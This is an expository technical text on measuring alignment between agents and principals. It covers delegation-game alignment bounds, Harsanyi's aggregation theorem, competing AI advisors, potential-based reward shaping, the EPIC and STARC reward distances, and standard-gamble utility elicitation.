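Sourbut and colleagues use the max norm and the midpoint shift to calculate the score for the two cars. At (A,A), (A,B), (B,A) and (B,B), the first car's normalised payoffs are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and the second car's are 0, −1/3, 1 and −1. Both cars have the same scale, so $\mu$ is the plain average of their normalised payoffs, which is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Each car's normalised payoffs are at distance 2/3 from $\mu$, so the collective alignment is 1/3.

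With $n$ players, collective alignment limits the gap between ideal and maximal welfare to at most $K\,(1-\mathrm{CA})\sum_i m^i/n$. The constant $K$ converts a distance between two utility functions into the largest difference between them at any one outcome, and it is 1 for both the max norm and the unweighted Euclidean norm. For the cars, $m^1$ and $m^2$ are both 3, so the limit is 2/3 × 6/2 = 2, which is exactly the gap between 6 and 4.

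Unlike individual alignment, collective alignment changes when we rescale one player's utility. The principals who disagree about X and Y have opposite preferences, but their collective alignment is about 0.67 because principal 1's scale is ten times principal 2's, so principal 1's utility mostly determines the total. If their scales were equal, the score would be 0. Collective alignment therefore makes sense only for players whose utilities are already in a common unit.

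A high collective alignment score doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. Each player gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the smallest amount allowed. As the number of possible amounts grows, the bonus becomes negligible next to the sums at stake, so collective alignment approaches 1, even though the players in equilibrium receive almost none of the money they could have had.

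### A bound on the principals' loss

Theorem 1 of Sourbut and colleagues combines these problems in one inequality. Hats mark quantities that belong to the principals, $w$ is average utility, and $\sigma$ is the profile that the agents play:

$$\hat w_\star-\hat w(\sigma)\;\le\;\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i\hat m^i(1-\mathrm{IA}^i)+r^*\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R(\sigma).$$

The left side is the principals' loss: the highest average they could have had, minus the average they get.

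The first term on the right covers disagreement within the pairs. $\mathrm{IA}^i$ is the individual alignment of pair $i$, and a principal with a larger scale $\hat m^i$ can lose more from the same amount of misalignment. The distance between the normalised utilities is $2(1-\mathrm{IA}^i)$, and it counts twice because the agent can misjudge both the outcome it brings about and the one that would have been best, which gives the factor of 4.

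The difference $w_0-w_\epsilon$ measures how far the agents' individual mistakes can lower their average utility. $w_0$ is the agents' average utility in their worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest average that can result when every agent errs within its own limit. An agent with a capability of 0.9 may fall short of its best reply to the others by up to a tenth of the utility range between its best and worst replies. Sourbut and colleagues show that for any positive error rate, however small, some game has ideal welfare in its worst equilibrium but almost the lowest possible welfare once the agents err at that rate.

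Collective capability, $\mathrm{CC}$, covers failures to cooperate. It measures how much welfare the agents achieve beyond $w_\epsilon$, as a fraction of the gap between welfare at the worst equilibrium and the maximal welfare $w_\star$. In a prisoner's dilemma, perfectly rational agents with a collective capability of 0 both defect. The definition doesn't depend on whether agents do better than this through promises, communication or institutions.

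The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' units into the principals', and lies between the smallest and the largest of the ratios $r^i$. No single factor is right for every pair if the ratios differ, so a remainder is needed:

$$R(\sigma)=\frac1n\sum_i(r^i-r^*)\,\big(u^i(\hat s_\star)-u^i(\sigma)\big),$$

where $\hat s_\star$ is the outcome with the highest average for the principals. If all the ratios are equal, or if the agents' collective alignment is 1, some choice of $r^*$ makes the remainder zero.

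In the example with X and Y, the agents share their principals' preferences and reach their own highest total, so the bound consists only of the remainder, which comes from the mismatch of units. With $r^*=1$, the remainder is ½ × 99 × 0.1 = 4.95. The principals' actual loss is 4.5, since their average is 5 under X and 0.5 under Y.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the relationships by simulation. They varied each of the four measures in turn from 0 to 1 while holding the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random delegation games with about ten outcomes, and averaged the principals' welfare over all the pure strategy profiles that agents with those values might play. Welfare rose with each measure. Sourbut and colleagues concluded that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, and attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate in a small game. Collective alignment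 limited how much welfare the principals could get. The pattern was similar in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds were looser.

These simulations hardly test the problem of units. The scale of every utility function was a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, so one pair's ratio could be at most nine times another's. In the example that factor is a hundred, and the agents' choice goes wrong only when it is more than ten. In a separate simulation of 100,000 games, Sourbut and colleagues fixed the ratios and made some unequal. Some principals then lost welfare even though their agents were perfectly aligned and reached their own highest total.

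### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding up utilities at all needs a justification, and John Harsanyi offered one in 1955. His theorem concerns several people and an overall ranking of lotteries, such as a social planner's. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- If everybody finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, the overall ranking strictly prefers it as well.

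The conclusion is that the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, $W=\sum_i a_i u_i+b$, with positive weights.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, describe Harsanyi's own proof as faulty and give a short alternative. Under the third assumption, the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody else is. The planner's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of the individuals' expected utilities, so $W=F(u_1,\ldots,u_n)$ for some function $F$. Mixing two lotteries mixes both their lists and the planner's expected utilities in the same proportions. The possible lists therefore form a convex set, and $F$ of a mixture of two lists is the same mixture of its values at those lists. This makes $F$ linear plus a constant, so $W$ is a weighted sum of the individuals'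 utilities plus a constant.

Suppose a third plan Z gives principal 1 a utility of 5 and principal 2 a utility of 0.5. Both are indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y, so the planner must be indifferent too. A planner who preferred Z because it treats the principals more equally would violate the third assumption.

The second assumption is controversial for a similar reason. In a well-known objection, Peter Diamond considered a good that only one of two people can have. A planner who doesn't care which of them gets it may still prefer to toss a coin, because that gives both a chance. This preference violates the independence axiom.

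The theorem also requires lotteries that independent players can't produce. Suppose two players each get 1 from choosing A and 0 from choosing B, whatever the other does. The planner's utility is 3 if both choose A, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If they choose A independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected utilities are $p$ and $q$, and the planner's is $p+q+pq$. This rises whenever either player's utility rises and the other's doesn't fall, so all three assumptions hold for mixed strategy profiles. But no weighted sum of the players' utilities gives the planner's values of 3, 1, 1 and 0.

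The problem appears when lotteries are correlated. Each player gets 0.5 from an even mixture of (A,A) and (B,B) and also from an even mixture of (A,B) and (B,A), but the planner gets 1.5 from the first mixture and 1 from the second. Harsanyi's theorem fails without correlated lotteries, but the uniqueness theorem for a single utility function holds with or without them.

### Whether the weights carry moral meaning

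Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe rankings of lotteries and need not measure well-being.

Suppose two people's utilities are the square roots of their well-being. One policy gives each person a well-being of 36, and another gives 100 to one person and 0 to the other. The first policy has the higher total utility, 12 against 10, but the second has the higher total well-being, 100 against 72. If we give both people equal weight in Harsanyi's sum, we choose the first policy, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being chooses the second.

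Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies by a weighted sum of utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but still defends Harsanyi's position. She argues that the established meaning of "well-being" wasn't precise enough to support Sen's objection. People could say which of two lives was better, but the word's ordinary meaning didn't determine how to compare the sizes of two improvements. She compares this with asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, which could refer to its sides, its faces or its volume. On her view, Harsanyi may therefore choose the meaning that makes the theorem apply, because it makes the word more precise without contradicting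 its earlier use.

Greaves's defence depends on there being no independent scale of well-being that fits the ordinary meaning better. She considers three candidates. We could count the steps between two levels of happiness, if there are only finitely many. We could use whatever quantity in the brain underlies happiness. Or we could add up separate contributions from things like health and housing, if their values don't depend on each other. She doubts the assumptions behind the first and third, and the second depends on future discoveries in neuroscience. She also sees no reason why a count of brain states should track how much an improvement matters. Her conclusion about the meaning of "well-being" is tentative, and someone who thinks, as Sen does, that they can judge the sizes of improvements directly has little reason to accept it.

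A separate objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theorem doesn't fix a common unit for different people's utilities, even if each person's utility measures her well-being. If we multiply $u_1$ by 100 and divide its weight by 100, the planner's ranking stays the same. We can therefore make all the weights equal by choosing the units, so equal weights don't show that the planner treats people equally. Greaves accepts this objection and grants that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. In the example, a planner who satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions may choose either X or Y.

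Coulhon and Mongin derive equal weights from further assumptions. They consider a rule that assigns a planner's utility function to every possible list of individual utility functions. If the planner's utility for a lottery always depends in the same way on the individuals' utilities for it, the weights are the same for every list. If swapping two people's utility functions also makes no difference, the weights are equal. But rescaling a person's utilities can change the rule's choice even though that person's preferences stay the same, so somebody still has to choose the scales before applying the rule. With equal weights, for example, it chooses X if principal 1's utilities for X and Y are 10 and 0, and Y if they are 0.1 and 0.

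### Proposals for a common unit

One simple proposal is to rescale each principal's utility function to run from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best. X and Y then tie. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and the result depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose we add a plan that principal 1 values at 100 and principal 2 at 0. X falls to 0.1 on principal 1's new scale, and Y now beats it by 1 to 0.1, although nobody's view of X or Y has changed.

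Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism suggests a different unit. An *impartial observer* imagines having an equal chance of being each person, and ranks lotteries over being a particular person in a particular outcome. If certain to be principal 1, the observer must rank lotteries as principal 1 does. The observer must also compare being principal 1 under X with being principal 2 under Y, and those comparisons fix the unit. This assumes that the observer can make these comparisons, and different observers might make them differently. Sen pointed out that they rest on introspection, like the judgements of well-being that Harsanyi distrusted.

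We could also measure utility by what people would pay. If principal 1 would pay $10 to get X instead of Y, and principal 2 would pay $1 to get Y instead of X, this method favors X. It assumes that a dollar matters equally to both, but Greaves treats it as a platitude that $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, looks for the unit in bargaining. He accepts an outcome only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both *efficient* (it has the highest total) and *equitable* (it shares the gains fairly). Suppose the principals can agree on a lottery between X and Y, they get nothing without an agreement, and fair means equal. If we multiply principal 1's utility by more than 1/10, only X is efficient, and principal 1 gets everything. If we multiply it by less, only Y is efficient, and principal 2 gets everything.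 At 1/10, every lottery is efficient, and a fair coin toss is also equitable. But if principal 1 could get 8 without an agreement, equal gains would require a 90% chance of X. The result therefore reflects bargaining power, which may have little to do with need.

Sourbut and colleagues point out that the agents do not need a common unit. For artificial agents, "welfare" may have no meaning beyond the preferences expressed in their behaviour. Agents that achieve all possible mutual gains reach a Pareto-efficient result, and every such result maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights may reflect instructions from the principals or the rate at which the agents trade one good for another, and they may be unfair. To judge whether the result is good for the principals, we still need a common unit for the principals.

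### Competition between agents for one user

When several agents serve one person, we only need to know how well off that person is. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* studies a user who consults several AI systems before making a decision. The systems all have the same information, which she lacks, but each has its own utility function over her actions. Each system's provider first commits to how the system will converse, and the user then makes the best use she can of all the systems.

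The condition on their utilities is that some weighted average of them, plus a constant, is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own utility for every action and every state of the world:

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the user's utility function, $U_i$ is agent $i$'s, $a$ is her action and $y$ is the state of the world. The weights $w_i$ are again non-negative and add up to one.

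The paper's example is a doctor who consults systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each system's utility equals the doctor's, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug she prescribes, one system gets the bonus, so the average of their utilities is the doctor's utility plus 0.15. The condition holds with no error, even though both systems are biased. It would fail if one company stayed out of the market.

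The first theorem assumes that one perfectly aligned agent could tell the user which action is best for her, given everything that she and the agents know. If so, then in every Nash equilibrium between the providers, she does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than she would with that agent. Suppose she did worse than this. Any one of the agents could switch to telling her the best action, and she would act on it whichever agent told her. Her utility would rise by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the weighted average of the agents' utilities would rise too. At least one agent would therefore gain by making the switch, which can't happen in an equilibrium. In the doctor's case, whenever the better drug isn't the one she would have prescribed, its sponsor gains if she finds out.

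In this argument, each agent only compares the utilities it gets from two of its own strategies, so we never need to compare one agent's utility with another's. If we rescale an agent's utility, we can adjust its weight to compensate. (The weights then no longer add up to one, but the theorem doesn't need them to.) The mismatch of scales that led two perfectly aligned agents to choose Y therefore isn't a problem here.

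The paper uses three sets of data to test whether the condition is realistic. In the first test, a language model with a hand-written prompt stands in for the human and judges 1,000 ethical scenarios, and up to 100 rephrased versions of the prompt serve as the imperfect agents. The second is the film-rating experiment mentioned above. The third uses opinion polls, with real people's answers as the targets and language models' answers as the agents. In all three, the best weighted combination of agents was substantially closer to the target than the best single agent.

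A combination can put all its weight on one agent, so the best combination fits the same data at least as well as the best single agent. Only the size of the improvement is evidence. The poll results are the most informative. The agents in the ethics test were variations on the target itself, and their errors were more likely to cancel than those of companies with similar commercial interests.

The paper also simulates a market in which the user tests all the agents and then relies only on the one that serves her best. It proves a similar guarantee for this arrangement without the assumption about what an aligned agent could tell her. In the simulated equilibria, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted from the error $\varepsilon$, and sometimes much better.

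## Reward functions that rank policies alike

In every game so far, each player has made only one choice. An agent controlling a delivery van or a robot makes thousands of choices in a row, and each one affects what it can do next. Designers of such agents usually write down a *reward*, a number for every step, instead of a utility for every possible course of events. Two reward functions can assign different numbers to almost every step and still rank every way the agent could behave in the same order.

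### From steps to values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its task is usually modeled as a *Markov decision process*, with a set of *states* and a set of *actions*. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state $s'$ is random, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent then gets the reward $R(s,a,s')$. A *policy* $\pi$ specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. A reward after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards. The *value* $J(\pi)$ of a policy is the expected return when the agent follows $\pi$.

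Suppose a van is either in town or at the beach. It starts in town, and at each step it stays where it is or drives to the other place. It gets a reward of 0 for staying in town, −1 for driving to the beach, 2 for staying at the beach and 0 for driving back. With $\gamma=1/2$, driving to the beach and staying there is worth −1 + 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 1. Never leaving town is worth 0, and driving back and forth forever is worth −4/3.

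The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often each transition happens, with the same discount:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a,s')=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(S_t=s,\,A_t=a,\,S_{t+1}=s').$$

The policy's value is the sum of each entry of $\eta^\pi$ times its reward, $J(\pi)=\sum\eta^\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$. If the van drives to the beach and stays, the entry for the drive is 1 and the entry for staying is 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, so the value is again 1 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1.

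Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, just as expected utility is linear in the probabilities of a lottery. Any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, although the corresponding claim failed for players who randomise independently. For example, if the van's policy is to leave town with probability 1/3 at each step and then stay at the beach, its occupancy measure is halfway between those of never leaving and leaving at once, and its value is 1/2. The proof that compares everything with gambles between the best and the worst therefore applies here too. If two reward functions rank all policies alike, then $J_2=a\,J_1+b$ with $a$ positive.

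This determines the values of policies, but not the rewards. Occupancy measures can't be just any list of numbers, because the van can only leave a place if it started there or arrived there one step earlier. For every state $s$, with $\mu_0(s)$ as the probability of starting there,

$$\sum_{a,s'}\eta^\pi(s,a,s')=\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{x,a}\eta^\pi(x,a,s).$$

### Potential shaping

Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*. If we multiply the equation for each state by its potential, add the equations and rearrange, we get

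$$\sum_{s,a,s'}\eta^\pi(s,a,s')\,\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)=-\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,\Phi(s).$$

The left side is the value of an extra reward of $\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ at every step. The right side doesn't depend on the policy, so adding this extra reward, called *potential shaping*, changes the value of every policy by the same amount. As with strategic equivalence in games, that amount depends only on something the agent can't influence, in this case the starting state.

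We can also see this along a single trajectory. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. The next step subtracts what this one added, so the total after $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

Let the potential be 2 in town and 6 at the beach.

| | Stay in town | Drive to the beach | Drive back | Stay at the beach |
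|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Extra reward | −1 | 1 | −5 | −3 |
| Shaped reward | −1 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

Driving to the beach had the lowest reward of the four moves and now has the highest. Across those moves, the correlation between the two reward functions is about −0.03. But the values of the three policies all fall by 2, the potential of the town, from 1, 0 and −4/3 to −1, −2 and −10/3, so the policies stay in the same order.

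Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent hints about its progress without changing what it should do. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still uses the method, building the potential with help from a model that interprets images and improving it during training. A bad potential doesn't change which policy is best, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it can change how quickly the agent learns.

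For tasks that end after finitely many steps, both papers also require the potential to be zero in every state where the task can end. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it. If the van's task ended after one step, the original reward would be 0 for staying in town and −1 for driving, but the shaped reward would be −1 for staying and 0 for driving. With zero potential at the end, staying would get −2 and driving −3, which keeps the original order. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) meets the condition when it trains an agent to hold conversations. The real reward comes only after the last turn, and the paper uses potentials to spread it over earlier turns. Each conversation's total reward stays the same because there is no discounting and the potential is zero at both ends.

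### All the reward functions that agree

Like potential shaping and positive scaling, *S′-redistribution* preserves the ranking of policies. It changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same, and is named after the symbol for the next state. Suppose the road is sometimes closed, so the van reaches the beach with probability 80% when it sets out from town and otherwise ends up back in town. Raising the reward for a successful trip by 1 and lowering the reward for a failed one by 4 leaves the average reward for setting out unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. A policy determines only whether the van sets out, so no policy can take advantage of the difference. S′-redistribution also allows any change to the rewards for transitions that never happen.

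Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that nothing else is possible. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state. (Rewards in a state it can't reach would be free to vary without affecting any policy.)

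The proof counts dimensions. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ average rewards, one for each action in each state. Skalse and Abate show that the occupancy measures, also grouped by state and action, form a region with $n(k-1)$ dimensions. That leaves $n$ independent ways to change the average rewards without changing any difference in value between policies. Potential shaping supplies $n$ of them, one for each state's potential, so there are no others. In the van example, there are four pairs of a place and an action, the occupancy measures have two dimensions, and there are two potentials.

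The ranking applies to one environment and one discount factor. If the road were closed half the time, the redistributed reward for setting out would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 lower on average than the original, which could change the best policy. Potential shaping preserves the ranking whatever the transition probabilities are, but it still depends on the discount factor. If $\gamma$ were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the van's original reward would give 0 for never leaving town and −0.5 for going to the beach to stay. The shaped reward in the table would give −1.25 and −0.25, which reverses the order.

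### Lotteries over trajectories

Comparisons between policies reveal less about returns than comparisons between all lotteries over trajectories. If we treat each trajectory as an outcome and its return as the utility, the uniqueness theorem applies, so the ranking of all such lotteries determines the returns up to a positive affine transformation. With the unreliable road, these lotteries let us compare a trip that certainly succeeds with one that certainly fails, a comparison that no policy offers. S′-redistribution would then be detectable, because it raises one return by 1 and lowers the other by 4.

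Potential shaping can still change the reward at each step without changing the ranking of lotteries over trajectories, so even the returns don't determine those rewards. For the ranking to stay the same, the potential must be equal in every possible starting state, a special case that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define separately in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose the van might start at the beach. Under the original reward, starting there and staying is worth 4, and starting in town and driving to the beach to stay is worth 1. Under the shaped reward they are worth −2 and −1, so the preference reverses. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that some potential can always reverse the preference between two distributions over trajectories when their distributions of starting states differ. Ordinary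 comparisons of policies avoid the problem because all policies share the same distribution of starting states.

Some preferences over trajectories can't come from any reward function of this kind. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the van leaves for the beach immediately or never leaves. This gives the same occupancy measure as leaving with probability 1/3 at each step, so every reward function with $\gamma=1/2$ values the two plans equally. If somebody dislikes the step-by-step plan because the van might leave late, representing their preferences requires a utility function over whole trajectories.

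### The EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance between reward functions called *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It can be used to estimate how close a reward function learned from data is to the true one, without training an agent on the learned reward and seeing how well it does. A bad result from that test may come from the training, and a good one may not carry over to another environment.

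EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, and the two changes cancel because the formula subtracts the second reward. A change in the potential of $s'$ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant. With both places equally likely, the van's original and shaped rewards both become 0.125, −0.125, −1.375 and 1.375, in the order of the table.

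The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions. This distance equals one minus the individual alignment score of the standard forms, if the score uses the mean and the Euclidean norm. EPIC therefore ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

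In a three-by-three grid, a reward function with rewards everywhere and one with hardly any have an EPIC distance of 0 because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Two other reward functions are 0.27 apart, although they have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for one of them takes a detour to avoid a cliff, so training an agent without slipping would not have revealed the difference.

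Gleave and colleagues also tested simpler methods on an agent that moves along a line. The correlation between the returns of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56 for two equivalent reward functions, because the agent's starting point was random and shaping changes returns by different amounts from different starts. Searching directly for the closest equivalent reward function gave 0.58 and took 31 hours. EPIC gave an estimate below 0.001 in less than two hours.

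They then learned reward functions for a maze in several ways and trained agents on each function. The returns below use the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances use transitions from an agent that moves at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
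| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

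Small distances mostly went with good returns, even in the new maze. Agents trained on two of the learned rewards did better there than agents trained on the true reward, so training adds some noise. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward function to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal. Neither the random agent nor the expert goes there much, so the distance measured with either is tiny, but an agent trained on this reward does terribly. The mixture gives a larger distance because its agent sometimes gets round the wall and then strays from the goal.

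EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, which here is the value lost under the true reward $R_A$ by following the best policy for another reward $R_B$:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ limits how much more often any transition can occur under the best policies than under the coverage distribution. If the distribution gives zero probability to a transition that those policies make, no finite $K$ works. The mirage comes close to this case because the random agent rarely visits it.

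### What EPIC leaves in

The bound grows with $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$, the size of the rewards, which may have little to do with how much the agent can gain or lose. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this to construct the worst possible case. It starts with two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders, shrinks both until their rewards are tiny, and adds the same huge reward to a transition that never happens. Their EPIC distance is then close to 0, but the best policy for one is still the worst for the other.

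EPIC distance can also be positive between reward functions that rank policies identically. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for taking one particular action in one particular state. The first reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves to a certain other state, and the second swaps these values. Both rank policies by how often they take that action, so they agree in every environment, but their EPIC distance is positive. An earlier alternative called DARD does use the environment's transition probabilities, but Skalse and colleagues show that rewards for impossible transitions can affect it too.

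Their own distances, the STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison), remove both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, work out its value $V(s)$ from each state, and replace the reward by

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=E\big[R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma\,V(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ now follows the environment's real transition probabilities. This measures how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start. If the fixed policy for the van is never to drive, then driving to the beach gets 1, driving back gets −4 and staying anywhere gets 0. The shaped reward gives the same four numbers. Dividing by a norm removes the scale, so the ranking of all policies in this environment depends only on the signs and the ratio of the 1 and the −4. The last step is to measure the distance between the two normalised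 results.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an agent moves from one policy to another that is at least as good under $R_2$, its loss under $R_1$, as a share of the range between the best and worst values under $R_1$, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such move, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can guarantee a lower bound in every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC distances avoid this problem because each is defined for a fixed environment, and the constants in the bounds depend on that environment.

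Any two distances with both kinds of bound differ by at most constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. Their own experiment suggests that the constants matter in practice. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and calculated how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for STARC with the Euclidean norm, and 0.873 for STARC with the sum of absolute values.

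STARC distances are harder to estimate when there are too many states to list. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate distances from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 2. A reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have been at 0, but its estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The order is right, so the estimates can still show which of several learned rewards is closest to the true one. But it isn't possible to conclude from an estimate of 0.90 that two reward functions agree completely. Skalse and colleagues think noise inflated the estimates, because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors can't cancel.

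*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also addresses sampling. It proposes a distance called SRRD for data that cover few of the possible transitions. In one test on a 20-by-20 grid, the paper compared a reward function with a shaped copy and added increasing amounts of random noise to the copy. SRRD did better than the other methods when the noise was small. Once noise outweighed the shaping, every method did about as well as comparing the rewards directly, because potential shaping accounted for little of the difference.

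## Testing from observed choices

The tests so far start from two known utility or reward functions. Nobody has these functions for a person, or for most AI systems, so we have to infer the utilities from choices. The usual method is to ask the questions that the uniqueness proof relies on.

### The standard gamble

Such a question is called a *standard gamble*. Someone chooses between getting an outcome for certain and a gamble between her best and worst outcomes, and we adjust the probability of the best one until she is indifferent. As in the proof, that probability is the outcome's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent and the principal agree on which of $n$ outcomes is best and which is worst, we need only $n-2$ probabilities from each of them.

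Few people can name such a probability exactly, but we can narrow it down with yes-or-no questions. We start at 50%. If she prefers the sure outcome, we try 75% next, and otherwise 25%. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow it to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. For an outcome with utility 0.7, that range is 69.5% to 70.3%. With ten outcomes, we need to test only the eight between the best and the worst, which takes 8 × 7 = 56 questions.

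If the agent and the principal give different answers to any of these questions, and neither is indifferent, their preferences differ. If all their answers match, their utilities for each outcome differ by less than 1/128. This limits how much the agent can cost the principal. Let $u$ be the principal's utility function and $v$ the agent's, and suppose the agent chooses $M$ although the principal prefers $L$. The principal's loss is

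$$E_L[u]-E_M[u]=\big(E_L[u]-E_L[v]\big)+\big(E_L[v]-E_M[v]\big)+\big(E_M[v]-E_M[u]\big).$$

The first and last brackets are each less than 1/128, and the middle one is at most zero. So the loss is less than 1/64 of the distance between the principal's worst and best outcomes.

More questions shrink this bound, but no finite number of strict choices brings it to zero. If someone strictly prefers $L$ to $M$, the difference in expected utility is positive, and it stays positive after a small enough change to one outcome's utility. With finitely many such preferences, some change is small enough to preserve them all. So if there are at least three outcomes, there is always another utility function that fits the same choices but isn't a positive affine transformation of hers. A finite set of strict choices can therefore prove that two people have different preferences, but not that they have the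 same ones.

When players randomise independently, a gamble between the best and the worst outcome may not be available. For P4, we would instead use profiles in which each car independently takes route A with the same probability. P4's indifference probabilities were 50% for (B,A) and about 28% for (A,B). If $x$ and $y$ are the utilities of (A,B) and (B,A), these answers give two equations:

$$y=0.25+0.25\,(x+y),\qquad x\approx 0.079+0.202\,(x+y).$$

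The solution is $x=0.2$ and $y=0.4$, which matches P4's payoffs of 4 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 20.

All this assumes that people answer without mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time, and one early mistake sends every later question to the wrong part of the scale. Researchers therefore usually repeat questions and fit a statistical model to the answers.

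### Watching players who randomise

Preferences are harder to test by watching a game than by asking questions, because an observer sees which action a player takes but not the probability the player gave it. A player who takes the Autobahn may have chosen it with certainty or with a probability of 40%. Repeated play helps, but slowly, because estimating a probability of 40% with a typical error of one percentage point takes 2,400 plays. The player also has to keep the same mixed strategy throughout.

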